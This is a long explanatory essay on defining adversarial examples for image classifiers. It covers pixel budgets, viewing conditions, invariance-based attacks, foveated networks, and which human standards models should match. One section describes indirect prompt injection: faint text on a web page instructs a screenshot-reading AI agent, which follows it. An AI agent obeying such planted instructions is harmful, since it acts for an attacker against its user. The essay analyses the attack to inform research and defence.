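A pixel budget is the easiest definition to apply because a computer can check it without human judgment, as RobustBench does. But people can perceive changes of equal pixel distance very differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch next to a version with a pineapple in place of the bird. The two are 19 apart in ℓ2 distance, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one by any pixel distance, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

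Another definition relies on what people can see. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw and colleagues describe a "true perceptual threat model", which contains every perturbation that fools a model but that people can't perceive. (A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do.)

Tramèr and colleagues instead define adversarial examples using a hypothetical oracle that gives every image its true label or rejects it as unrecognisable. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone creates to make the model's output differ from the oracle's. No such oracle is available, so researchers usually limit the size of the change to an image and assume that its true label stays the same.

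Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by the attacker's purpose, as an input that someone designed to make a model err, whatever it looks like. The glossary of NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it similarly, as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The glossary entry leaves out visibility, which the main text includes in its description of a typical image attack.

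Defining attacks by purpose still requires a human standard for images, because an attacker can only cause an error if there is a right answer. The right answer for a photograph of a dog depends on human judgment, whereas whether a program is malicious depends on what it does when it runs.

A change is best called *adversarial* if someone designed it to make a model err, and *benign* if a person would still give the original answer. The first term describes the change's origin and the second its effect, so the terms are not opposites. A faint pattern designed to make a network answer "crab" instead of "dog" is both if people still see a dog. If an artist paints a crab over the dog, the change is neither, because it alters the right answer and wasn't meant to fool a model.

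### Attackers who need not hide

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker can submit | Example | What people have to see or miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that people can't tell from a given original | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling | They must miss every difference |
| A copy that keeps the content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match | Viewers must still be able to enjoy the fight |
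| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and human guards | The guards must not become suspicious |
| Anything that carries a particular message | Spam | The recipient must understand the advertisement |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone | Nothing |

People watching a pirated match want the attack to succeed and will tolerate cropping, borders or a recording of someone else's television, so the attacker has no reason to limit the change to a few intensity levels per pixel. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help, since an attacker may escape blame or use the same method for longer. But they found no case in which an attack would fail just because someone could see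 the change.

Later incidents fit this argument. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, not optimised perturbations. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, so it may miss the most skilful attacks.

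The argument applies to security. Someone who wants to know whether a network sees as people do can learn a lot from a perturbation that no real attacker would use. For that purpose, the attack is only a way to find images, and people's responses to those images are what matter.

### Adding the viewing condition

Gilmer and colleagues also note that whether a change is indistinguishable depends on how much time observers have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. The claims "people can't see it" and "people keep the label" are incomplete without such details, which are easy to add. Let c be a viewing condition and x an image.

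- **D_c(x)** is the set of images that an observer in condition c can't tell apart from x.
- **L_c(x)** is the set of images to which an observer in condition c gives the same label as x.

The observer answers "Are these the same?" for D_c and "What is this?" for L_c. Because the question differs between the two sets, c covers only gaze, attention, viewing time and picture size. When people disagree about a label, we can define L_c by the majority's answer. A change from x to y is invisible under c if y is in D_c(x), and benign under c if y is in L_c(x).

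If c stays the same, every image in D_c(x) should also be in L_c(x), since an observer who can't tell two images apart has no basis for labelling them differently. This holds only for true metamers, because a difference below threshold can still change how an observer categorizes a borderline image.

A better view generally makes D_c smaller, because the observer notices more, but it can remove some images from L_c and add others.

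| Change | At a glance | On careful inspection | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled grass at the edge of the lawn | Unseen | Seen, still a dog | In both conditions |
| Spider perturbed towards "snake", from Elsayed and colleagues | Mostly "snake" | "Spider", by their account | Only on inspection |
| A 3 that becomes an 8 on a sign in peripheral vision | Unseen | Seen, a different number | Only at a glance |
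| Handwritten 3 turned into a 5 | Probably "5" | "5" | In neither |
| Dog perturbed by Gaziv and colleagues' robustified network | Usually another animal | Not tested | Unknown on inspection |

A network that answers "snake" for the spider picture agrees with most people who saw it briefly, but it is wrong by the standard of a careful observer, who avoids that mistake. The road sign is more worrying because the hurried observer reports no change even though the right answer has changed. A model that copied this observer would get the number wrong.

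### One pattern at two viewing distances

Even a careful observer's D_c depends on how large the picture appears. A photograph 224 pixels across and 10 centimetres wide on the screen fills about 5.7° of the visual field from a metre away, which gives 39 pixels per degree. From 25 centimetres it fills about 22.6°, which gives just under 10 pixels per degree. The finest stripes it can hold are one pixel wide, so each cycle of light and dark takes two pixels. These stripes repeat about 20 times per degree from a metre away, but only about five times from 25 centimetres.

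A contrast sensitivity curve plots how well people detect stripes of different fineness. For someone looking straight at a bright screen, sensitivity typically peaks at a few cycles per degree and then falls steeply. Suppose the observer needs a contrast of 0.5% to see stripes at five cycles per degree and 4% at 20. (These are round figures for illustration. Real thresholds vary with the person, the brightness of the screen and the size of the striped area.) Contrast here means

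(brightest − darkest) / (brightest + darkest)

measured in light, not in pixel values. A screen's light output rises roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2. On a mid-grey patch with a value of 128, stripes that go up and down by one step out of 255 therefore have a contrast of about 1.7%. They are invisible from a metre away and visible from 25 centimetres.

Stripes of 8 steps, the full CIFAR-10 budget, have a contrast of about 14%. That exceeds both thresholds on plain grey, so the observer sees the stripes at either distance. But most photographs contain texture, which makes faint patterns of similar fineness harder to see. If texture raised both thresholds fivefold, to 2.5% at 25 centimetres and 20% at a metre, the stripes would be obvious at the nearer distance and invisible at the farther one. The network's answer would be the same at both distances because the pixel values don't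 change.

Real perturbations mix fine and coarse patterns, so they would appear gradually as the observer moved closer. Moving closer also pushes the left and right edges of the photograph further into peripheral vision, from about 2.9° to 11.3° away for an observer looking at the middle. Fine stripes there may be hard to see until the observer looks at them. A statement such as "people can't see changes of 8/255" therefore needs at least a picture size, a gaze position and a description of what the pattern covers.

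### Distances learned from networks

Since pixel distance predicts visibility poorly, researchers have looked for a better measure. Laidlaw and colleagues used one called LPIPS, which compares images by how a neural network responds to them. If φ(x) is a long list of the network's internal responses to x, suitably scaled, the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

An attacker may then make any change that keeps d below a limit, including shifts and recolourings that would exceed a pixel-based limit. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the allowed changes closely approximate the set of changes that fool a model without people noticing. They trained networks to resist such changes, and report that this defence also works against types of attack not used in training.

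That is an advantage over a pixel budget, which tends to produce networks that resist only the kind of change the budget describes. But d(x, y) is a single number for each pair of images. In the example above, it is the same from a metre away as from 25 centimetres, and it doesn't depend on where the observer looks. At best, a limit on d approximates D_c for one condition. Matching several conditions would require a different distance measure, or at least a different limit, for each.

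Later comparisons with people suggest that this would be hard. For photographs shown to one side of where people were looking, even the best of the 12 measures that Mahncke and colleagues compared in 2025 was much less accurate than a model given the distortion settings. Asking people directly, as Fazlija and colleagues did the same year, is slow but measures a known condition.

A learned distance can also be small for images that look different to people. Even two images at distance zero, which are model metamers at every stage the distance uses, may look nothing alike. Including the network's early stages should reduce these errors, but an attacker can search for the ones that remain.

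### When a model ignores too much

A model can also err by keeping its answer when the true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, to distinguish them from sensitivity-based ones, where the model's answer changes but the true label doesn't. They turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering only 20 pixels, and networks with excessive invariance still classify it as a 3.

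Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already found this failure in networks that recognise digits and photographs. They could alter the part of almost any image that determined its category without changing the network's internal responses. They partly blamed the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the correct label. A network can satisfy this objective without using all the information relevant to the label.

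Making networks robust within a pixel budget can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues define ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label:

ε\*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that x + Δ has a different label

Images that people would reject as unrecognisable don't count. For the goldfinch, ε\* is at most 19, because a change of that size turns it into a pineapple. But some larger changes, such as slightly stronger random noise, leave it a goldfinch. If engineers make a network robust only to changes smaller than 19, an attacker can still look for a change of size 25 that fools the network while people still see a goldfinch. If they make it robust to every change up to 25, it has to call the pineapple a goldfinch. No single limit avoids both failures, because some images with a changed label are closer to the original than some that keep its label.

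### The trade-off in numbers

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One author also altered 50 digits by hand for each type of budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

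| Allowed change | Made by | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a few pixels (median 25) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. People almost always agreed with one another on unaltered digits, so the relabelling wasn't due to careless answers.

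One of the networks was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. People had relabelled 37 of those digits, so a network that always kept the original label could agree with them on at most 63. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but "robust" in the proof means keeping the original label, even when people no longer think that label is right.

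The most direct evidence for the trade-off comes from comparing defended networks with an ordinary one. When people had relabelled a digit after the program changed a few pixels, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, while five networks designed to resist attacks did so between 27% and 58% of the time. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network gave the new label a third of the time and an adversarially trained one never did, though people had relabelled only 21 of these digits. The team then trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, and agreement with people fell as the size of the changes increased. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that networks trained to resist bounded changes were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than undefended ones.

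Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can ignore such important changes and still do well on ordinary tests because the dataset is narrow. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good one in MNIST, and small changes barely affect it. A network that relies on such clues passes the test and keeps its answer under attack. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

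This seems to conflict with the finding by Feather and colleagues that adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. But their search started from noise and matched the network's internal responses, while the digit attacks made limited changes to an existing picture and used only the final label. Adversarial training could remove many invariances that people don't share far from any photograph and still make the network too insensitive to changes close to one.

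MNIST budgets are also much larger than those used for photographs, since 0.4 is about 102 steps out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues cite smaller changes with similar effects. In one study, a perturbation of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and in another, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to matter for photographs once networks became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that CIFAR-10 has reached that point at 8/255, because hundreds of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. There is no comparable evidence for ImageNet at 4/255.

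### How a generous human tolerance invites the same failure

Replacing the pixel budget with human judgements doesn't remove the trade-off if the people judging weren't looking closely. Suppose engineers measure which changes to a number plate people miss in peripheral vision, then train a plate reader to ignore those changes. Crowding makes the middle characters hard to identify, so many of the changes they miss replace one character with another. The plate reader would learn to confuse plates that people can tell apart by looking directly at them.

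Let g be a glance and k a careful look. Training a model to give one label to everything in D_g(x) makes it mislabel every image in D_g(x) that is outside L_k(x). A more generous tolerance is likely to include more such images. Using D_k(x) avoids this, because a careful observer who sees no difference won't change the label. But D_k(x) is small, so a model could label everything in it correctly and still fail when someone puts a visible sticker on a road sign.

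For a task judged by careful observers, a model should ideally keep its label throughout L_k(x) and change it outside. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no distance provides a shortcut to this. If a distance placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one, anyone could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing that distance is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. The proof doesn't rule out a distance that predicts well what people can *see*, which is an easier problem, but such a distance won't mark where labels change.

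### Faint text in a screenshot

Some AI agents operate a computer by reading screenshots. Suppose an attacker publishes a web page containing an instruction in text that is almost the same color as the background. A user who glances at the page sees only an ordinary article, but the agent reads the instruction and follows it.

Under a pixel budget, whether hidden text counts as adversarial depends on its exact shade. Text a few steps from the background colour is within the limit and slightly darker text is not, even if the user notices neither and the agent follows both. The budget also requires an original for comparison, and there may not be one, since the attacker could have written the whole page.

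Whether the attack is adversarial by this definition depends on whose perception is the standard. A careful observer who enlarges the page can see the text, so by that standard the attack isn't adversarial. A user glancing at the page doesn't see the text until they happen to look at the right spot, so the attack is adversarial for them until then.

The result of the label test depends on the question. If the question is what kind of page it is, the user and the careful observer both answer "an article" with or without the faint text, so the change is benign. If the question is what the page tells the reader to do, the faint instruction changes the careful observer's answer. By that standard, the agent read the page correctly but made a mistake in following the instruction.

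Judging a perturbation by the attacker's purpose is the only test that gives the same answer for every observer. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection exploits systems that combine untrusted input with instructions from a source that should be trusted more, such as the application's designer. It is indirect when the attacker controls something the system reads, such as a web page, instead of typing to the system directly. Neither definition requires the text to be hidden, so the same instruction in large black letters would still be an attack. Fainter text makes the user less likely to notice in time. The draft successor to this taxonomy, which NIST (2026) released in November for comment until 18 December, focuses on attacks on agents.

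The agent's error is treating a stranger's words as its user's. Training it to ignore faint text, so that it sees only what the user sees, would leave it open to instructions in ordinary black text. The agent would also miss pale small print about a fee, which a careful reader would want it to find.

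## What could a model be asked to match?

Someone who has an AI agent read a web page wants it to catch the small print they would miss. A psychologist who wants to explain why people miss small print needs a model that misses it too. The user wants a system that works and the psychologist wants an explanation of human vision, so they have good reason to judge their models by different standards. There are at least five candidates. One could require a model to

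- ignore only the information that human vision irretrievably loses,
- agree with a careful observer about what an image shows,
- reproduce the whole pattern of human performance across viewing conditions, errors included,
- match the people who are present where the system is used, or
- get the task right, whatever people would say.

### Ignore only what people can't recover

If two lights produce the same cone responses, a person can't tell them apart, whatever the task and however closely they attend. Ignoring the difference therefore can't make a model worse than people at any task, which is why one might limit a model's invariances to differences of this kind. Researchers who study metamers come closest to proposing this limit. Kamao and colleagues suggest measuring human metamers first and then designing models that share them.

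When people can move their eyes, they permanently lose very little visual information. A network could ignore exactly what they lose and still call a dog a crab after a faint but visible change. People lose much more when their gaze is fixed, but matching this larger loss helps only when the system knows where the person is looking, as a headset with an eye tracker does.

Even so, the standard can rule out some unfair comparisons. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) points out that some adversarial perturbations are too small to change a colour value by even one step on an ordinary display, so the network receives them but a person looking at the screen doesn't. If only the network changes its answer, we learn little about how either processes images.

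### Agree with a careful observer

Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about falling objects. When they drop their toys, poor control of their hands hides that knowledge. Firestone argues that researchers should make similar allowances when they compare people with machines.

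By this reasoning, a person who calls a spider a snake after seeing it for 70 milliseconds probably knows what spiders look like. A careful observer has time to use that knowledge. Firestone's distinction is therefore a good argument for using the careful observer as a standard, though he doesn't propose this himself. A model held to that standard could learn what people know without copying their lapses. The hypothetical oracle in Tramèr and colleagues' definition of adversarial examples serves much the same purpose, and Bartoldson and colleagues approximated it with three people.

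Accounting for human limits and test conditions can remove or confirm an apparent difference between people and networks. Firestone describes a study by Ullman and co-workers in which people recognised an object from a small patch of a photograph but suddenly failed when the patch shrank slightly. Networks declined gradually on the same patches. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and co-workers selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks failed suddenly too. Kim and co-workers trained nine networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. The networks stayed at or near chance. Blurry vision couldn't explain why people did better, and both people and networks chose between two answers, so Firestone takes this difference to be a deep one.

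Researchers risk matching models to an imagined observer who never makes mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, even people with unlimited time mislabelled more than a tenth of the unperturbed photographs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using real people's answers, giving those people the same options as the network, and leaving out images on which they disagree. The standard then does not cover ambiguous images, which is acceptable for checking a classifier's labels but a serious gap for anyone studying perception.

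The performance–competence distinction also doesn't determine which human limits count as superficial. Firestone treats the eye's blur as a constraint on performance. For a security engineer, crowding is one too, because a careful observer can avoid it by looking directly at the letter, but someone studying peripheral vision is trying to explain crowding itself.

### Reproduce the whole pattern, errors included

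Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that models of human vision should explain the results of controlled experiments instead of competing to make the best predictions. Such experiments, which change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis, can reveal when a network gives the same answers as people for different reasons. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, describes a network that appeared to do as well as people until experimenters swapped the vertical positions of an object's parts. People then classified the object differently, but the network didn't. It had apparently learned which parts were present but not how they were arranged.

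In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) also concluded that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They argue that a model can be good in several ways, so researchers have to be clear about what they want it for. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), a commentary on an article by Bowers and colleagues, Wichmann and colleagues accept that networks fail at many psychological tasks, including crowding and uncrowding. But they caution that such failures often don't last. For example, networks used to rely on texture much more than people do, but some now rely on shape about as much as people do.

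*Visual Search Asymmetry* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model that shares a weakness of human vision, the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze, also shares human biases in search. People find a curved line among straight ones more quickly than a straight line among curved ones. The researchers took a network trained to classify photographs and made its pooling windows grow with distance from the centre of gaze. Their model, eccNET, compares the search display with a picture of the target, moves its gaze to the best match, and repeats this until it lands on the target. It was not trained to search, but in five out of six experiments the version of the task that was easier for people was also easier for the model. In the sixth, people showed only a small difference, and the model showed the opposite one.

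When the team retrained eccNET on photographs with altered statistics, the asymmetry disappeared or changed, which suggests that the asymmetry comes from experience with natural images. A test that counted only correct answers could not have led to that explanation, because eccNET always finds the target eventually. However, a separate program checks whether eccNET has landed on the target, so the model predicts where people look but not whether they recognise what they find there.

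Matching everything that people do is an endless task unless researchers decide how close is close enough. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another. Their test covers both behaviour and internal responses. Let M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) be a chosen measure of the distance between the responses of individuals i and j, and let Xₘ be the model's responses to the same stimuli. Researchers then compare two sets of distances:

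Δ_organism = all M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for pairs of different individuals

Δ_model = M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for each individual

The model passes if the two sets don't differ significantly in a statistical test and its distances aren't systematically larger. On common tests of the monkey inferior temporal cortex, the models that Feather, Khosla and colleagues reviewed reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, but they fall far short of it in part of the frontal cortex.

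A study of eight people would provide only 28 distances between individuals and eight between the model and a person, so a poor model could pass because the data are too sparse. The authors acknowledge this risk and recommend recording more neurons and using more stimuli. An equivalence test like the one in SCOOTER would be stricter. The proposal also doesn't specify the viewing condition, so a model could pass with brief displays and fail with longer ones.

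A system that reproduced the whole human pattern would miss pedestrians in peripheral vision and misread crowded number plates. A system could also fail the test by being too capable, since Feather, Khosla and colleagues note that researchers generally don't consider "super-human" models brain-like. These are strong reasons not to use the standard for a security product, but they aren't reasons to reject it in psychology, where a model that never makes human mistakes doesn't explain them.

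### Match the person who is there

A driver looking at a car's centre console may not see a pedestrian who would be obvious to anyone looking at the road. *SideEye* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) uses this scene to demonstrate a network that simulates the information available in peripheral vision. A warning system could use such a simulation to work out what the driver has probably missed. The simulation would have to match what this driver can see at that moment. Matching a careful observer's answers would not help, because the careful observer sees the pedestrian. *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024) likewise gives predicting whether a driver will detect a hazard as a reason to build networks with human-like peripheral vision.

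A car that misses the same things as its driver is dangerous. The designer can avoid this by using two models, one that finds pedestrians and another that predicts what the driver has noticed. The car sounds an alarm when it detects a pedestrian the driver has probably missed. Only the model of the driver has to match human perception, and its predictions have to change with the driver's gaze and attention.

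### Judge the task, not the resemblance

Some tasks have correct answers that don't depend on what people perceive. A pedestrian is on the road whether or not anyone sees them, and a biopsy can show that a doctor and a network both misread a scan. For these tasks, there seems to be no reason to make a system match human perception, since that would penalise it for avoiding human mistakes.

Several of these authors leave room for this view without arguing for it at length. Firestone separates comparing machines with people from the engineering goal of building machines, and Feather, Khosla and colleagues accept that the brain is "not necessarily the ceiling of intelligence". The view has a limit, however, because many labels rest only on human judgement. No independent test can establish whether a scrawl is a 3 or an 8, or whether a distorted picture still shows a chair, so a careful observer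 is the best available standard for those images. Where a measurement or an official record does settle the answer, engineers should use it, and human labels are only a cheaper approximation.

### Do human limits make networks harder to fool?

The goals of explaining human perception and making models secure would conflict less if the limits of human vision helped make it robust. A network with peripheral vision might then be both more human-like and harder to attack.

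Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, looked for a connection by starting from networks that were already robust. They made model metamers from the second-to-last stage of an adversarially trained network and of an ordinary one, and "texforms" from a texture model of peripheral vision.

Twelve people judged the images while looking at the centre of the screen. In one task, three images appeared in turn in peripheral vision for 100 milliseconds each, and people picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre of gaze and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it. Images from the ordinary network were easy to distinguish from the originals at every distance from the centre of gaze. Images from the robust network became harder to distinguish further out, and performance was close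 to chance slightly beyond 30°. Performance with the texforms fell similarly.

Harrington and Deza conclude that the robust network captures some of what peripheral vision does, but part of the resemblance comes from the design. They chose the texform settings so that texforms and robust images would score similarly on a computer measure of distortion. The ordinary network's images looked nothing like the photographs, so people could tell them apart even with very coarse vision. The robust images keep the photograph's rough layout and change the detail, and people would have trouble seeing that kind of change in peripheral vision however it was made. The experiment also doesn't show that giving a network peripheral vision would make it robust.

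Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this more directly. Their method, R-Blur, adds random noise to each image before the network receives it, then blurs the image and fades its colours, with both effects growing stronger further from a chosen point of gaze. This point was random during training, but during testing the network used five points where another program predicted people would look.

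Shah and Raj attacked the network with Auto-PGD, a strong attack that uses full knowledge of the network to change the image step by step. They ran 25 steps and found that more steps reduced accuracy only slightly. The table gives their ImageNet results. The attack column averages over several attack sizes, the largest of which could change each colour value by about 2/255, half the RobustBench limit.

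| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| First stage modelled on V1 | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur made the network harder to fool, but much less so than adversarial training did. Its advantage over the ordinary network shrank as the attacks grew. On ImageNet and Ecoset, another large collection of photographs, R-Blur networks were right 35–44% of the time when the limit was about 0.5/255, and 18–22% at about 1/255. The ordinary network was right about 10% of the time at the smaller limit and never at the larger one. A separate method that gives statistical guarantees produced similar accuracies for R-Blur, so the gains against small attacks are probably real.

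Only part of R-Blur's gain came from imitating peripheral vision. When Shah and Raj removed one component at a time, the noise added during training mattered most. Blur that increased with distance from the centre of gaze came next, while uniform blur of the same strength helped very little. R-Blur's clearest advantage over adversarial training was on corruptions not designed to fool a network, where it was about five percentage points better.

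Comparisons with other foveated networks are difficult because the attacks differ in strength. Shah and Raj cite a 2021 network by Gant and colleagues that applied texture-like distortions in the periphery and kept 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 1.3/255. But that attack had only five steps, and a longer one might have lowered accuracy further.

### Half a year of computing, and still no crowding

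Because blur doesn't reproduce crowding, Harrington and colleagues used a version of Rosenholtz's texture model to transform COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. The resulting dataset, COCO-Periph, simulates the information available 5°, 10°, 15° and 20° from the centre of gaze. Making one image can take more than five hours, and the whole dataset took more than six months of computing time.

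The team tested whether networks could use this information as well as people. Ten people saw two versions of a photograph, one with an object and one with the object removed, and had to say which contained it. An eye tracker monitored their gaze. Networks did a similar task with the transformed images. The researchers then estimated how far from the centre of gaze an object could be before accuracy fell to 75%. This distance was over 5° greater for people than for networks with standard training. Training a network on COCO-Periph increased its distance by nearly 5°, but it still did worse than people.

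People looking directly at the transformed images did about as well as when they saw the originals in peripheral vision, so the images contained enough information for the networks to do better. People did worse when a scene contained more objects and better when the target was large, but neither made much difference to the networks, including those trained on COCO-Periph. Simulating the information lost in peripheral vision was therefore not enough to reproduce how people use the information that remains.

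The researchers did not test adversarial attacks. They did test 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, and the results were mixed. Training on COCO-Periph helped with distortions that warp the image but slightly hurt with noise. The average score, on a scale where the standard network got 17.3, was 17.5 for a network fine-tuned on the dataset and 16.7 for one trained on it from scratch. (The paper's text says that the network trained from scratch improved, but its table of results shows the opposite.)

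### Measuring a target that moves

A researcher who wants a model to match people across viewing conditions first needs to know what people can distinguish in each condition. One way to find out is MAME, Kamao and colleagues' adaptive method for measuring thresholds.

To decide how to alter a picture, the researchers passed 1,000 photographs through an adversarially trained network. At an early, a middle and a late stage, they measured how strongly each pair of filters responded together, added up over the whole image. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, this is

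G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

These sums describe the image's texture without recording where anything is. The team then used independent component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the main ways the sums varied between photographs. They kept three for each stage and allowed changes in both directions along each, which gave 18 ways to alter a picture.

The task was like Freeman and Simoncelli's, except that one of the two images was always the original photograph. The network chose only the kind of alteration, while the observer's answers determined how large it had to be. If the network's features are a poor guide to human vision, the thresholds are still valid measurements, but the experiment may miss other changes that people can't see.

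People at the resulting thresholds could partly tell the images apart, so it is too strong to call these thresholds boundaries of human metamers, as Kamao and colleagues do. For a model meant to match human performance by degrees, the full curve from chance to near-perfect accuracy is more useful than a single boundary.

Each of the eight observers completed 25 trials for each of the 18 alterations at three distances from the centre of gaze. That makes 1,350 trials, which took between two and a quarter and three hours. Suppose we also wanted to compare cued with uncued attention, short with long displays, and a question about whether two images match with a question about what they show. Testing every combination would need

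3 distances × 2 attention conditions × 2 durations × 2 questions × 18 alterations × 25 trials = 10,800 trials

At the same pace, this would take each person 18 to 24 hours, or longer if the long displays had no time limit. Dedicated observers could manage it, since those in Broderick and colleagues' experiments completed even more. But with 25 trials, the standard error of a score near the threshold is about nine percentage points, which is small enough for an average over the 18 alterations but too large for any one of them. Halving the error would take four times as many trials.

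The visibility of a change also depends on the photograph, so measuring separate thresholds for each one would multiply the number of trials again. Kamao and colleagues estimated thresholds across a set of 614 photographs. Measuring them separately for just 20 would take 216,000 trials per person, or at least 360 hours.

A shorter plan is to choose one standard condition and vary one thing at a time. That needs six viewing conditions instead of 24, and 2,700 trials, or about five hours per person. It would miss interactions between conditions, such as the one Yeshurun and Carrasco found between involuntary attention and distance from the centre of gaze. A sensible design would start with the six conditions and then add the combinations where earlier research suggests an interaction.

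### Three images, five verdicts

The table gives the response that each standard would require for three images: the dog photograph with scrambled grass at the edge, the spider that Elsayed and colleagues perturbed towards "snake", and a speed-limit sign that a vandal has changed from 30 to 80. The question for the first two is which animal the picture shows, and for the third it is what the speed limit is.

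| Standard | Scrambled grass | Perturbed spider | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore only what people can't recover | Register the change | Register the change | Register the change |
| Careful observer | "Dog" | "Spider" | "80" |
| Whole human pattern | "Dog", noticing the grass only when looking at it | Mostly "snake" at a glimpse, "spider" on inspection | "30" if the change is missed in peripheral vision, "80" when looking at the sign |
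| Person in the setting | Headset user looking at the nose: no visible change | Person who gets a glimpse: "snake" | Driver who saw the old sign and is now looking at the console: "30" |
| The task itself | "Dog" | "Spider" | "30", the legal limit |

People can see all three changes when they look straight at them, so a model that may discard only information people cannot recover must register all three. This requirement doesn't determine what the model should output. A network could register every blade of grass and still misclassify the dog as a crab.

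The two aims differ most clearly in the spider example, where "snake" predicts what people say after a glimpse but is useless for identifying spiders. In the sign example, a careful observer's answer differs from the one the driving task requires, because the vandal has changed the number but not the law. A car that reads the sign perfectly would still need a map or some other record to find the right speed. If its task were only to read signs, the correct answer would be "80", so even a standard that makes no reference to people depends on which question the engineer asks.

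Some of these verdicts conflict only because an ordinary classifier has to give one answer per image. A model that took the viewing condition as an input could answer "snake" for a 70-millisecond glimpse and "spider" for a long look at the same image. A psychologist could test it across the whole range of viewing conditions, and an engineer could set it to a long viewing time, though it would still make the mistakes that careful people make. eccNET already changes its responses with the gaze point and search target, but it has no setting for how long each image is shown.
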